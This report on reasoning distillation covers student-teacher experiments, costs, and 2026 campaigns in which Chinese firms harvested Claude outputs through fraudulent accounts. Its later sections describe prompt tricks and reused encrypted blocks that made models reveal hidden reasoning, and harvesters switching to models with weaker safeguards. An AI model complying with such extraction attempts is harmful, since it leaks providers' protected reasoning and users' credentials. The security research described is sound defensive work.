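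Traces from a free model worked just as well for this student. It reached about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH with Allouah and colleagues' main teacher, an open model with 7 billion weights. The commercial teachers showed only summaries of their reasoning, so their full reasoning might have worked better. Still, a developer training a small student on ordinary problems has little reason to pay for a leading model.

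The reasoning used to train a student can come from a model other than the teacher. GPT-5.6 Luna shows only its final responses, so *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) used a separately trained model to write reasoning that could have led to each of them. A student trained on Luna's responses and this reasoning scored 8.93 points higher on GSM8K, and 6.40 points higher on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, than one trained on the same responses alone. Some of that gain must come from the model that wrote the reasoning.

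### From copying style to copying ability

Distillation through an API looked much less promising in 2023. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mainly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse.

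The student models had copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style. In one example, Gudibande and colleagues asked ChatGPT and a student model how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. Both answers had an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's was mostly right and the student's was entirely wrong. A crowdworker without the relevant training could easily miss the student's errors.

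Imitation worked better for a narrow task. A student model trained on the 6,000 synthetic questions came close to ChatGPT on questions of the same kind. Gudibande and colleagues found that a larger base model improved general ability far more than additional conversations did, and they advised open-source developers to work on their base models instead of imitating ChatGPT.

Developers have since followed that advice, and they now have better text to imitate. The 2023 conversations mostly contained finished answers, while reasoning models produce long worked solutions. In mathematics and programming, developers can also check the results automatically and discard wrong solutions.

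DeepSeek's smallest student model outperformed OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o at competition mathematics but still did worse on science questions that need more factual knowledge. The student had 1.5 billion weights and learned from R1's 800,000 samples by supervised fine-tuning alone. On AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, it solved 28.9% of problems on an average attempt, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 33.8%, compared with 49.9% for GPT-4o.

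Fine-tuning a medium-sized model on another model's answers also worked better than training it with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek fine-tuned one model with 32 billion weights on R1's samples and gave another of the same size more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The first scored 72.6% on AIME and the second scored 47.0%.

### How far a student can rise

Researchers disagree about whether a student can learn to solve problems that were previously beyond it. To study this, they compare its success on a single attempt with the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $s$, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

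$$1-(1-s)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. The model can therefore solve the problem, even though a single attempt will usually fail.

In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) trained a student model on a teacher model's solutions to problems the student could already solve. The student became more accurate on single attempts, but the range of problems it could solve at all did not grow. DeepSeek's own distilled model, trained on the 800,000 samples, improved on both measures. Kim and colleagues conclude that copying a teacher's reasoning patterns makes a student more reliable, but that only new knowledge lets it solve new problems. However, DeepSeek's model also had much more training data, which may explain part of the difference.

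*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) found that students' gains from training were limited by what they could already solve. Students with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion weights wrote their own solutions, and the teacher, Qwen3-8B, scored every token. In all 27 combinations of student size, training set-up and test, the student's success rate on one attempt after training was lower than the share of problems it had solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts before training. Problems that a student had never solved before training accounted for at most an eighth of the gain.

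The teacher's accuracy also limited the students' accuracy, and smaller students fell further below it. When the models reasoned at length before answering, the largest student reached 76% of the teacher's accuracy and the smallest reached 34%. The smallest students often kept writing until they hit the length limit, even after producing the correct answer.

The limit set by the student's ability can rise. On AIME 2026, the hardest test in *Solving Without Stopping*, the share of problems that the 4-billion-weight student solved at least once rose from 40% to 70%. The experiment provides little evidence about much larger students. A company with a strong base model would start with far more problems within reach, so it would have more to gain before reaching this limit.

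### Learning from a closed teacher in long tasks

Commercial customers increasingly use models as agents, which take many steps to repair a program or build a website. Imitating the teacher's text is poor training for this work, because the student soon faces situations that were not in the teacher's example. *ActionOPD* (2026) therefore gives the student credit for choosing the same action as the teacher, whatever words it uses. Average scores on four tests outside the training tasks rose by 3.3 to 6.9 points. The stronger of the two teachers produced the better students.

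*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, November 2026) instead let the student send the teacher questions in its own words at any point. The paper treated the teacher, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, as a closed model by using only its written replies. The student had 4 billion weights and worked on tasks in five areas, including shopping, coding and web design.

When a run with help succeeded, Luo and colleagues stored it. Later the student tried the same task alone. A second copy of the student, which could see the stored run, then scored each token of the new attempt. For a token $y$, the feedback was

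$$A = \log q^{+}(y) - \log q(y),$$

where $q^{+}$ is the probability from the copy that had seen the stored run and $q$ is the probability from the copy that had not. A positive value made the token more likely in future. In this way the student obtained detailed feedback on every token, which normally requires the teacher's probabilities, from nothing but the teacher's text.

The student's average score without help rose from 45.3 to 59.8, while the teacher scored 80.7. ActionOPD, the best of the five other text-only methods, reached 51.2. But a student trained by reinforcement learning on task rewards, with no teacher, reached 54.2. Practice alone could therefore account for most of the 14.5-point gain, and the teacher's advice added perhaps 5 or 6 points.

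The student's score depended heavily on how it used the advice. When Luo and colleagues kept the conversations but left out the token-by-token feedback, the student scored 62.4 with the teacher available and only 47.5 without it, because it had learned to rely on the teacher. Direct imitation of the successful runs gave 55.4. With the complete method, the student scored almost the same with help as without, and it also improved on two outside tests of programming and computer work. Luo and colleagues tried only one teacher and students of up to 9 billion weights, so nobody yet knows how well this works for a model close to the frontier.

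### Why reinforcement learning limits the method

Reinforcement learning is hard to replace with another model's text because the student has to learn from its own attempts. In DeepSeek's version, the model writes 16 attempts at each question and a check gives each one a reward $r_i$. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

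If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

This procedure estimates how a small change to the model would affect its own success rate, so the attempts have to be typical of what that model writes. A developer could in principle use a teacher's attempts by weighting each one by the student's probability of writing it, divided by the teacher's, but this correction is useless for long texts. If the student's probability is 5% lower than the teacher's at each of 1,000 tokens, the weight is $0.95^{1000}$, less than one in $10^{22}$. Most APIs also don't return the probabilities needed to compute the weights.

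A simpler problem is that a teacher's polished solution may contain the teacher's mistakes but not the ones the student tends to make. The student can learn to avoid its own mistakes only by making them and getting a low reward.

Text from another model can still provide a starting point. Fine-tuning on a few thousand worked solutions may reduce the number of questions that the model being trained always fails and would therefore learn nothing from. The other main way a stronger model can help at this stage is by grading answers.

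A strong base model can improve at reasoning without first imitating worked solutions. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, and its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The finished R1, which began with several thousand example solutions and went through further training stages, scored only slightly higher, at 79.8%. The examples made R1's reasoning easier to read, and R1 was also much better at general requests.

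R1-Zero's base model might have picked up reasoning traces from the web during pre-training, so DeepSeek repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version. DeepSeek's early attempts with two other models, of 7 and 16 billion weights, brought no real improvement, so the choice of base model still matters.

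A developer can save a lot of work by training on the answers of a model that someone else has improved with reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise a model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 62.6% to 74.8%. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the improved model's correct answers, and it reached 74.2%, so the copy gained almost the whole benefit through text. Fine-tuning on the original model's own correct answers gave only 63.4%. Fine-tuning the improved model on its own answers in the same way did not raise its score further.

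### The price of a training set

The experiments above make it possible to estimate what a useful set of answers costs. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at the same prices as Astra.

A small set could have the 5,238 school problems that Allouah and colleagues used. Suppose that each problem takes 100 tokens and each solution takes 1,024, the limit they set for their open teacher. The customer sends about 0.5 million tokens and receives 5.4 million. With Astra or Fable, this costs

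$$0.52 \times \$8 + 5.36 \times \$40 \approx \$219.$$

For general reasoning, a customer might want 800,000 samples, as many as DeepSeek made with R1. R1's reasoning averaged 8,793 tokens per problem on competition mathematics. At that length, the set would contain about 7 billion tokens.

| Training set | Output tokens | GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,238 school problems | 5.4 million | $219 | $55 |
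| 800,000 long solutions | 7.0 billion | $282,000 | $70,500 |

The larger figure could be too high or too low by a factor of two or more. The cost would be lower for easy questions, which need much less reasoning, or at the half-price rate that OpenAI lists for both of its models. But the customer would have to discard wrong solutions and buy replacements, and if the provider charges for hidden reasoning, the customer would also pay for text it never receives. Even so, a company that can afford to pre-train a large base model can easily afford the larger set, and a university laboratory can afford the smaller one.

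### What passes to the student

Hinton and colleagues suggested thinking of a model's knowledge as its mapping from inputs to outputs, independent of the particular weights that implement it. Distillation copies part of that mapping from a teacher model to a student. The student learns how the teacher lays out a solution, when it checks a result and what it answers, along with any errors that the developer fails to filter out.

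Those answers do not include the process that produced them. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a learning rate of three millionths. It doubled the maximum length of an attempt after 8,200 training steps, and performance immediately jumped. It also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps and searching systematically through partial solutions, but gave up on both. Outsiders know this because DeepSeek published it in *DeepSeek-R1*. They could not have worked it out from 800,000 samples of R1's text.

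Long traces contain some hints about how a model was trained. An engineer who reads a solution in which the model identifies an error and starts again can see that training produced this behaviour. The engineer can then try to reproduce it, but the trace doesn't show which rewards, problems or settings would do so.

Engineers who distill a model gain experience in choosing prompts, filtering answers and fine-tuning. When the teacher's developer releases a better model, the engineers can collect a new set of answers and catch up again. To get ahead of the teacher model, they would probably need a stronger base model and large-scale reinforcement learning of their own.

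## How much was taken through APIs and how far it closed the gap

Seven Chinese companies have used answers from Anthropic's Claude models to train competing models, according to two reports that Anthropic released in 2026. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the companies relied mostly on false accounts. Collecting a model's outputs in bulk to train a rival, against the provider's terms, is unauthorised harvesting, which differs greatly from ordinary licensed use. But the companies used the same interface as paying customers and never held Claude's weights, so their campaigns show how much a customer with enough accounts can extract through an API.

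### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first figures in February. Three companies had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude (one request and the model's reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made over 13 million, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek about 150,000. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When a new Claude model was released, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

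In September Anthropic published a longer report on misuse of Claude, with much larger numbers. The daily averages in the last column are calculated from the other two columns.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
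| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million exchanges, twelve times the February count. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but DeepSeek made 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Anthropic counted exchanges from three of the five companies for less than three weeks each, so those three companies' totals for the year are probably higher.

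The Alibaba figure is compatible with an earlier one if the campaign grew quickly after early June. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic, in a letter of 10 June, told two US senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures would count May and early June twice. If all 28.8 million exchanges came after 1 May, the other 122 million must have come in the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July, at 2.2 million a day. That is more than three times the letter's average of 640,000 a day, but below the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic recorded. Anthropic may also have traced more of the spring traffic to Alibaba by September, in which case the growth was less steep.

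The split between companies is less certain than the total. Alibaba used two main pools of accounts and moved to the second when Anthropic banned the first. Some of these accounts also sent requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because all three companies bought access from the same resellers.

### Reasoning traces and other people's conversations

The harvesters mainly wanted Claude's reasoning traces and its skill at programming and at long tasks with tools. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, then used the responses for supervised fine-tuning of its Qwen models.

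Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered reasoning that Claude had not shown them. Claude returned a coded reference that Anthropic's system could use to look up the reasoning if the customer continued the conversation. The two companies saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into full text in new sessions. One company, which Anthropic does not name, tested over 12,000 requests, each using a different trick to extract the reasoning. Most failed, and the company built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

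A harvester also needs realistic questions, and several companies took them from their own customers. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model, but Moonshot showed them Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did the same with selected requests from coding tools. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model but saved the sessions and later replayed them through Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model to collect more sessions.

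Two more companies got conversations through resellers. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from apps and routing services that logged their users' exchanges with Claude. MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company. The reseller offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, even MiniMax's own, and Anthropic concludes that MiniMax built it to collect training data. Anthropic's September report gives no exchange counts for either company. Providers can't count the transcripts a company buys, because the buyer never sends them a request.

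### Accounts from Google, OpenAI and the US government

Other American developers report similar campaigns. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting its hidden reasoning traces around the time DeepSeek released R1, in early 2025. According to CNAS, Google found over 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning in a single campaign, and OpenAI has seen the harvesters change their methods as its defences improved. Neither company has published totals comparable to Anthropic's, so most of what outsiders know about volume concerns Claude.

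The US government took up the accusation in April 2026, when the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo about mostly China-based actors who used proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

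Some dates in the advisory conflict with the models' public release dates. The agencies list a dozen American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September. Neither could have helped train R1, which DeepSeek released in early 2025, so the list is poor evidence about that model. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, which DeepSeek kept updating until the end of 2025.

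Moonshot could have used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, as claimed, but it had little time to do so. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and switched the model off worldwide for a time after the US government restricted it on 12 June. Any Fable 5 data could only have reached K3 late in its training.

Much of the practice is publicly documented. For AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. Alibaba's own researchers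 described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to reuse the result of one expensive query.

Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to bring AI into factories, but they don't tell companies to distil American models. When US officials raised the matter at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment.

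### From exchanges to training text

An exchange can be one sentence or a long stretch of programming, so the counts say little about how much training text they produced. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, tried to convert Anthropic's February figures into tokens in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, this gives

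$$16.4\text{ million} \times 10{,}000 = 164\text{ billion}, \qquad 16.4\text{ million} \times 25{,}000 = 410\text{ billion},$$

or roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. The table applies the same assumption to each company and compares the results with two known sets of fine-tuning data. One is from Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on. The other is from DeepSeek-R1, with a size that Epoch AI estimated.

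| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning set | 6.4 billion |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning set | 20 billion |
| DeepSeek's exchanges, February count | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot's exchanges, February count | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax's exchanges, February count | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba's exchanges, May to July | 1,500 to 3,800 billion |

MiniMax could have filled a fine-tuning set ten times the size of Olmo 3's, which Lambert thought would be a very reasonable size. MiniMax's share of the February total is 20 to 50 times as large as R1's fine-tuning set and Moonshot's is 5 to 13 times as large, but DeepSeek's is smaller than R1's set. CNAS's claim that the total exceeds R1's set by orders of magnitude, even when divided among the three companies, is therefore too strong.

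If the conversion is roughly right for Alibaba, the company collected about as much text as the 3.55 trillion tokens Microsoft AI used in the second stage of training MAI-Thinking-1, which is more than any developer needs for fine-tuning alone.

These figures probably overestimate the amount of usable training text. A model that works through a long programming task receives the earlier steps again with each new request, so many of the tokens in a session are repeats. Harvesters also discard wrong answers, and some exchanges produce no new training text. Z.ai made over 3 million exchanges in ten days of June, and most of them cleaned up reasoning it had already collected. Lambert says that in distillation generally, developers often use many tokens to get a few good ones.

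The text would have been cheap. At the $40 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2, 400 billion tokens would cost $16 million and 150 billion would cost $6 million. The harvesters used older models. They may have paid much less, because some resellers used stolen cards and the companies bought subscriptions in bulk to share among their developers.

### How far behind the followers are

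To find out what the access was worth, one would need two capability gaps for the same company, both in months:

$$\Delta = G_{\text{without access}} - G_{\text{with access}}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the effect of access, and only the second gap is observable. A company that is four months behind today might have been five months behind without access, or twelve.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. Its measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many tests into one score and accounts for how hard each test is. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

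Open and closed models are only rough stand-ins for followers and leaders, although most of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies. The measured gap also depends on the test. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier on Epoch AI's index when the model came out in July. On a popular index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, it was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind.

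Distillation could explain why K3 did better on the second index, which gives 58% of its weight to tool use and short programming problems, the same kinds of work the harvesters collected. But CNAS, which considers distillation a serious threat, warns against this kind of inference. Chinese companies would show the same pattern if they had put most of their effort into commercially useful skills.

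Both gaps may also be larger than they appear. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back their strongest models at the time, so comparing released models would miss part of their lead.

### Three ways to catch up

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay close behind. They can invent better methods, reproduce the leaders' methods, or use the leaders' models.

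The followers probably have no advantage in inventing new methods. Testing a method takes a lot of computing power, and the leaders can afford more experiments and higher salaries. DeepSeek has produced some important methods, but Epoch AI sees no reason to think that poorer companies find them faster.

Reproducing methods helps more. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. They worked from public information, and knowing it was possible helped. But the leaders copy from the followers too, especially when the followers publish their methods. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Z.ai still use far more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. If they had learned the leaders'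 methods, they would need to experiment much less.

Using the leaders' models is the only one of the three that clearly helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI guesses that it cuts the computing a follower needs several-fold, but the evidence is thin. After DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen models on R1's answers, the Qwen models matched the science test scores of other models that had needed several times as much pre-training. In mathematics the saving was a hundredfold or more. Broader comparisons suggest smaller savings. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but only part of its training involved distillation, so distillation saved at most sixfold.

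### Company know-how and computing power

A study from MIT offers some help in judging how much any company's private methods matter. For Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, the question was whether leading developers owe their position to such methods or to computing power. They collected 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and fitted

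$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $y_i$ is a model's score on a broad knowledge and reasoning test and $C_i$ is the computing used to train it. The term $\delta_t$ covers progress that all developers share by a given date, $\nu_j$ is the advantage of company $j$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever is left over for the single model.

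Dividing a term by $\beta_c$ turns it into a saving in computing. Shared progress added 0.692 by the last period, and $\beta_c$ is 0.789, so

$$10^{0.692/0.789} \approx 7.5.$$

Reaching a given score in late 2024 took 7.5 times less computing power than in early 2023. Differences between companies were larger. The most efficient developer matched the results of small developers with about a sixtieth of the computing power. For the leading models, though, computing power explained 80% to 90% of the performance.

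That last figure probably overstates the role of computing power. Mertens and colleagues start their frontier with Meta's Llama 2 70B and end it with GPT-4.5, which used 5,000 times as much computing. But OpenAI had already released GPT-4 when Llama 2 came out, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 26 times as much computing as Llama 2. Measured from GPT-4, the increase is about 190-fold, which still puts computing well ahead of shared progress.

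The study's company term is a more serious problem for measuring leakage, because it includes everything that makes one developer more efficient than another. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among the examples, so a company that trained on a rival's answers would appear to have better know-how of its own. The study also leaves out reasoning models and ends before most of the campaigns that Anthropic counted.

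Together with Epoch AI's guess, the study does permit a rough estimate in months. If access saves a follower a factor $k$ in computing, and the leaders' effective computing (actual computing times efficiency) grows by a factor $g$ each month, then

$$\Delta \approx \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}.$$

In the two years or so between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, computing grew about 190-fold and shared efficiency 7.5-fold, for a combined gain of about 1,400-fold, or 35% a month. At this rate, a follower with a tenth of the leaders' computing should be 7.6 months behind. A threefold saving from distillation would cut the gap by 3.6 months, to 4.0, and a fivefold saving would cut it by 5.3 months, to 2.3.

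The result of 4.0 is suspiciously close to the gap Epoch AI measured. A threefold saving from the followers' own engineering would produce the same number, and the growth rate rests on outside estimates of GPT-4.5's computing. The calculation is still useful for scale, and suggests that distillation is worth months and that a company that lost it would fall further behind but still be able to compete.

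### Main cause or one factor

A US official who knew about the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic takes a position between the two, saying that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted. In September it added that its own experiments had produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the companies collected, but it did not publish the results. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls on chips. That is no reason to doubt its logs, but its judgement of how much distillation helped deserves more caution.

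CNAS argues for a large effect mostly from how the companies behave. They are skilled and in a very competitive market, so they would hardly go to such trouble for nothing. A researcher at Fudan University has said that Chinese AI companies must end their reliance on shortcuts. China also lacks an industry that pays experts to write training data, so the companies must be getting it somewhere else. All of this is good evidence that distillation is worth the money, but it doesn't show that the effect is large, because a company would gladly spend $16 million to save a month.

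Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial. Adding another model's answers to a training set can unexpectedly make the student worse, and finding out which answers help takes research. The best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning on their own attempts, which no teacher can supply. Lambert considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible and guessed that a small team there had made them without the rest of the company knowing. That reading was fair in February but is harder to maintain after the 12.1 million exchanges of July.

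The blog Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese developers in 2026, describes distillation as a quick fix for a shortage of data. It argues that independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax need it most, because developers inside large technology groups can use their parent company's data. It also argues that permanently shutting off access would set the independents back temporarily while China built its own data industry. Anthropic's later figures weaken part of this argument because they show that Alibaba, a large technology group, harvested by far the most, although a company can harvest a lot without needing to.

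Outsiders cannot run the decisive experiment, which is to train a Chinese model with and without the distilled text. Even if they could, CNAS warns, such a training run could cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and the result might not hold for the next generation of models. A Chinese developer such as Alibaba would face fewer obstacles because it has its own base model, data and collection of Claude's answers. Alibaba has probably run smaller versions of the experiment to decide which answers to keep, but it has little reason to publish the results.

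Distillation plausibly accounts for several months of progress, and more in programming. The evidence doesn't show that it is the main cause. Nobody has compared it with the other causes, and the best available study of those found that computing power mattered most.

### Z.ai's late model

The events of November 2026 were closer to a natural experiment, because American providers had become better at blocking harvesters. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but did not. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times, cites two people on the delay. Only one gave a reason, attributing the delay partly to the providers' safeguards.

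So far, safeguards have pushed companies that harvest model outputs towards other models more than they have stopped them. Z.ai tried to collect answers about computer security from Anthropic's Fable model, and Anthropic observed it giving up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai's staff then moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Moonshot seems to have reacted the same way. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that it began distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out.

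A new US chip rule took effect on 19 November, and its effects are easy to confuse with those of the safeguards. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres outside China. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) reports that suppliers now need an export licence to provide such chips to a foreign data centre if it gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100 processors. By comparison, Microsoft AI used 8,192 processors to pre-train MAI-Thinking-1.

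According to Reuters' source, Z.ai's target for finishing training and releasing GLM-5.5 had already slipped from November to the end of December, partly because of the safeguards. Any further delay would come from the chip rule, which could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. People familiar with Moonshot's plans expect the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power.

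On these accounts, the safeguards have delayed Z.ai by about a month or two at most, while losing foreign chips could delay Moonshot by at least six months. This comparison somewhat understates the importance of distillation, because Z.ai already had millions of exchanges and could still get answers from other models, so it was never fully cut off. It also kept improving its existing models. In the week of the Reuters story it released GLM-5.4, built on an older model with 750 billion weights, and said that a new design let it match models about three times that size. The evidence that the safeguards caused Z.ai's delay is also weak, because it comes from a single source and developers miss release dates for many reasons.

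### How gains spread through open weights

Moonshot and DeepSeek publish the weights of most of their models, so whatever those models learned from Claude becomes available to everyone. The largest, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights. These models are weaker than Claude but much easier to learn from. A second developer can download one and distil it without a false account, a reseller or a bill for tokens. The developer can also see every probability the model computes, which Claude's API customers cannot, and so can use the full distillation method that Hinton and colleagues described.

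CNAS expects other Chinese developers to gain the most from this, because one company's successful campaign can benefit them all. Blocking a particular company therefore achieves less than it appears to. Anthropic is more worried about safety, since a model trained on Claude's answers is unlikely to inherit the protections against misuse, and nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. American companies also benefit because they can study the open models and accompanying papers, as Microsoft AI did when it built on DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method.

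Some of the gains stay private. Alibaba, which collected the most, offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API. Epoch AI sees signs that the company is moving further towards closed models.

Open weights also make the effect of access harder to measure. A company that has never sent Claude a request may have trained on the answers of Kimi or DeepSeek models, and so received part of the benefit indirectly. If so, comparing companies that harvested American models with companies that did not would understate the value of harvesting.

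## How providers limit what customers can take

Providers can make their models harder to learn from by returning less information with each answer and by turning away customers they distrust. Both measures also affect honest customers. A less complete proof, for example, is less useful both to a mathematician who wants to understand it and to a company that wants to train on it. Providers' contracts also forbid harvesting answers for training, and in 2026 the US government began looking for ways to punish foreign companies that do it anyway.

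### Fewer log-probabilities

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues' attack on the final layer, and most APIs now return few log-probabilities or none.

Honest customers lose an easy way to measure the model's confidence, which software can use to decide which answers a person should check. Developers also lose a way to compare models.

The restriction works fairly well against the attack that prompted it, which needs about fifteen times as many requests without log-probabilities. A large company could still afford that, but it would pay a lot for a fact of little use. The restriction does much less against distillation, because a student model can learn from sampled text alone.

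### Hidden reasoning and its recovery

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stopped showing customers their models' full reasoning. The customer sees a summary or nothing, and also receives the full reasoning in an encrypted block that they cannot read. The model needs its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues, and storing it for every customer would be expensive, so the customer's software keeps the block and returns it with the next request. An authentication tag lets the provider detect any change to the block.

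In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) showed that outsiders with only ordinary customer accounts could recover the reasoning as plain text from all three companies' APIs. This was possible because the providers had not tied each encrypted block firmly enough to the conversation, account and model that produced it; the encryption itself was not broken. Claude Fable 5 was an exception among the Claude models, because Anthropic had already restricted where its blocks could be used.

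Panfilov and colleagues measured how much reasoning they had recovered on 120 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces. For each problem, they compared the length of the recovered text with the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported. The two lengths were close for most problems on every model they tested, so they seem to have recovered nearly all of the reasoning in most cases. They had no original to check the text against, and text of the right length could still contain wrong words. But the recovered text was more detailed than the official summaries, and some of it contained credentials and personal details that appeared nowhere in the visible input.

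Hiding the reasoning can expose honest customers' secrets, a risk few of them had noticed. Software developers often publish logs of their sessions with a model, and they can't check the blocks of encrypted reasoning for secrets first. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 of these blocks from public repositories and found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials. The items from genuine user sessions included 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. Customers also can't inspect the reasoning to see why an answer went wrong.

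A provider can fix how it handles its blocks, and Google had stopped the August method from working by the time of a second study in September. In that study, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) asked whether the summaries that providers show on purpose leave out enough to protect the teacher model. They rebuilt approximate reasoning from summaries and final answers, then used it to train Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model.

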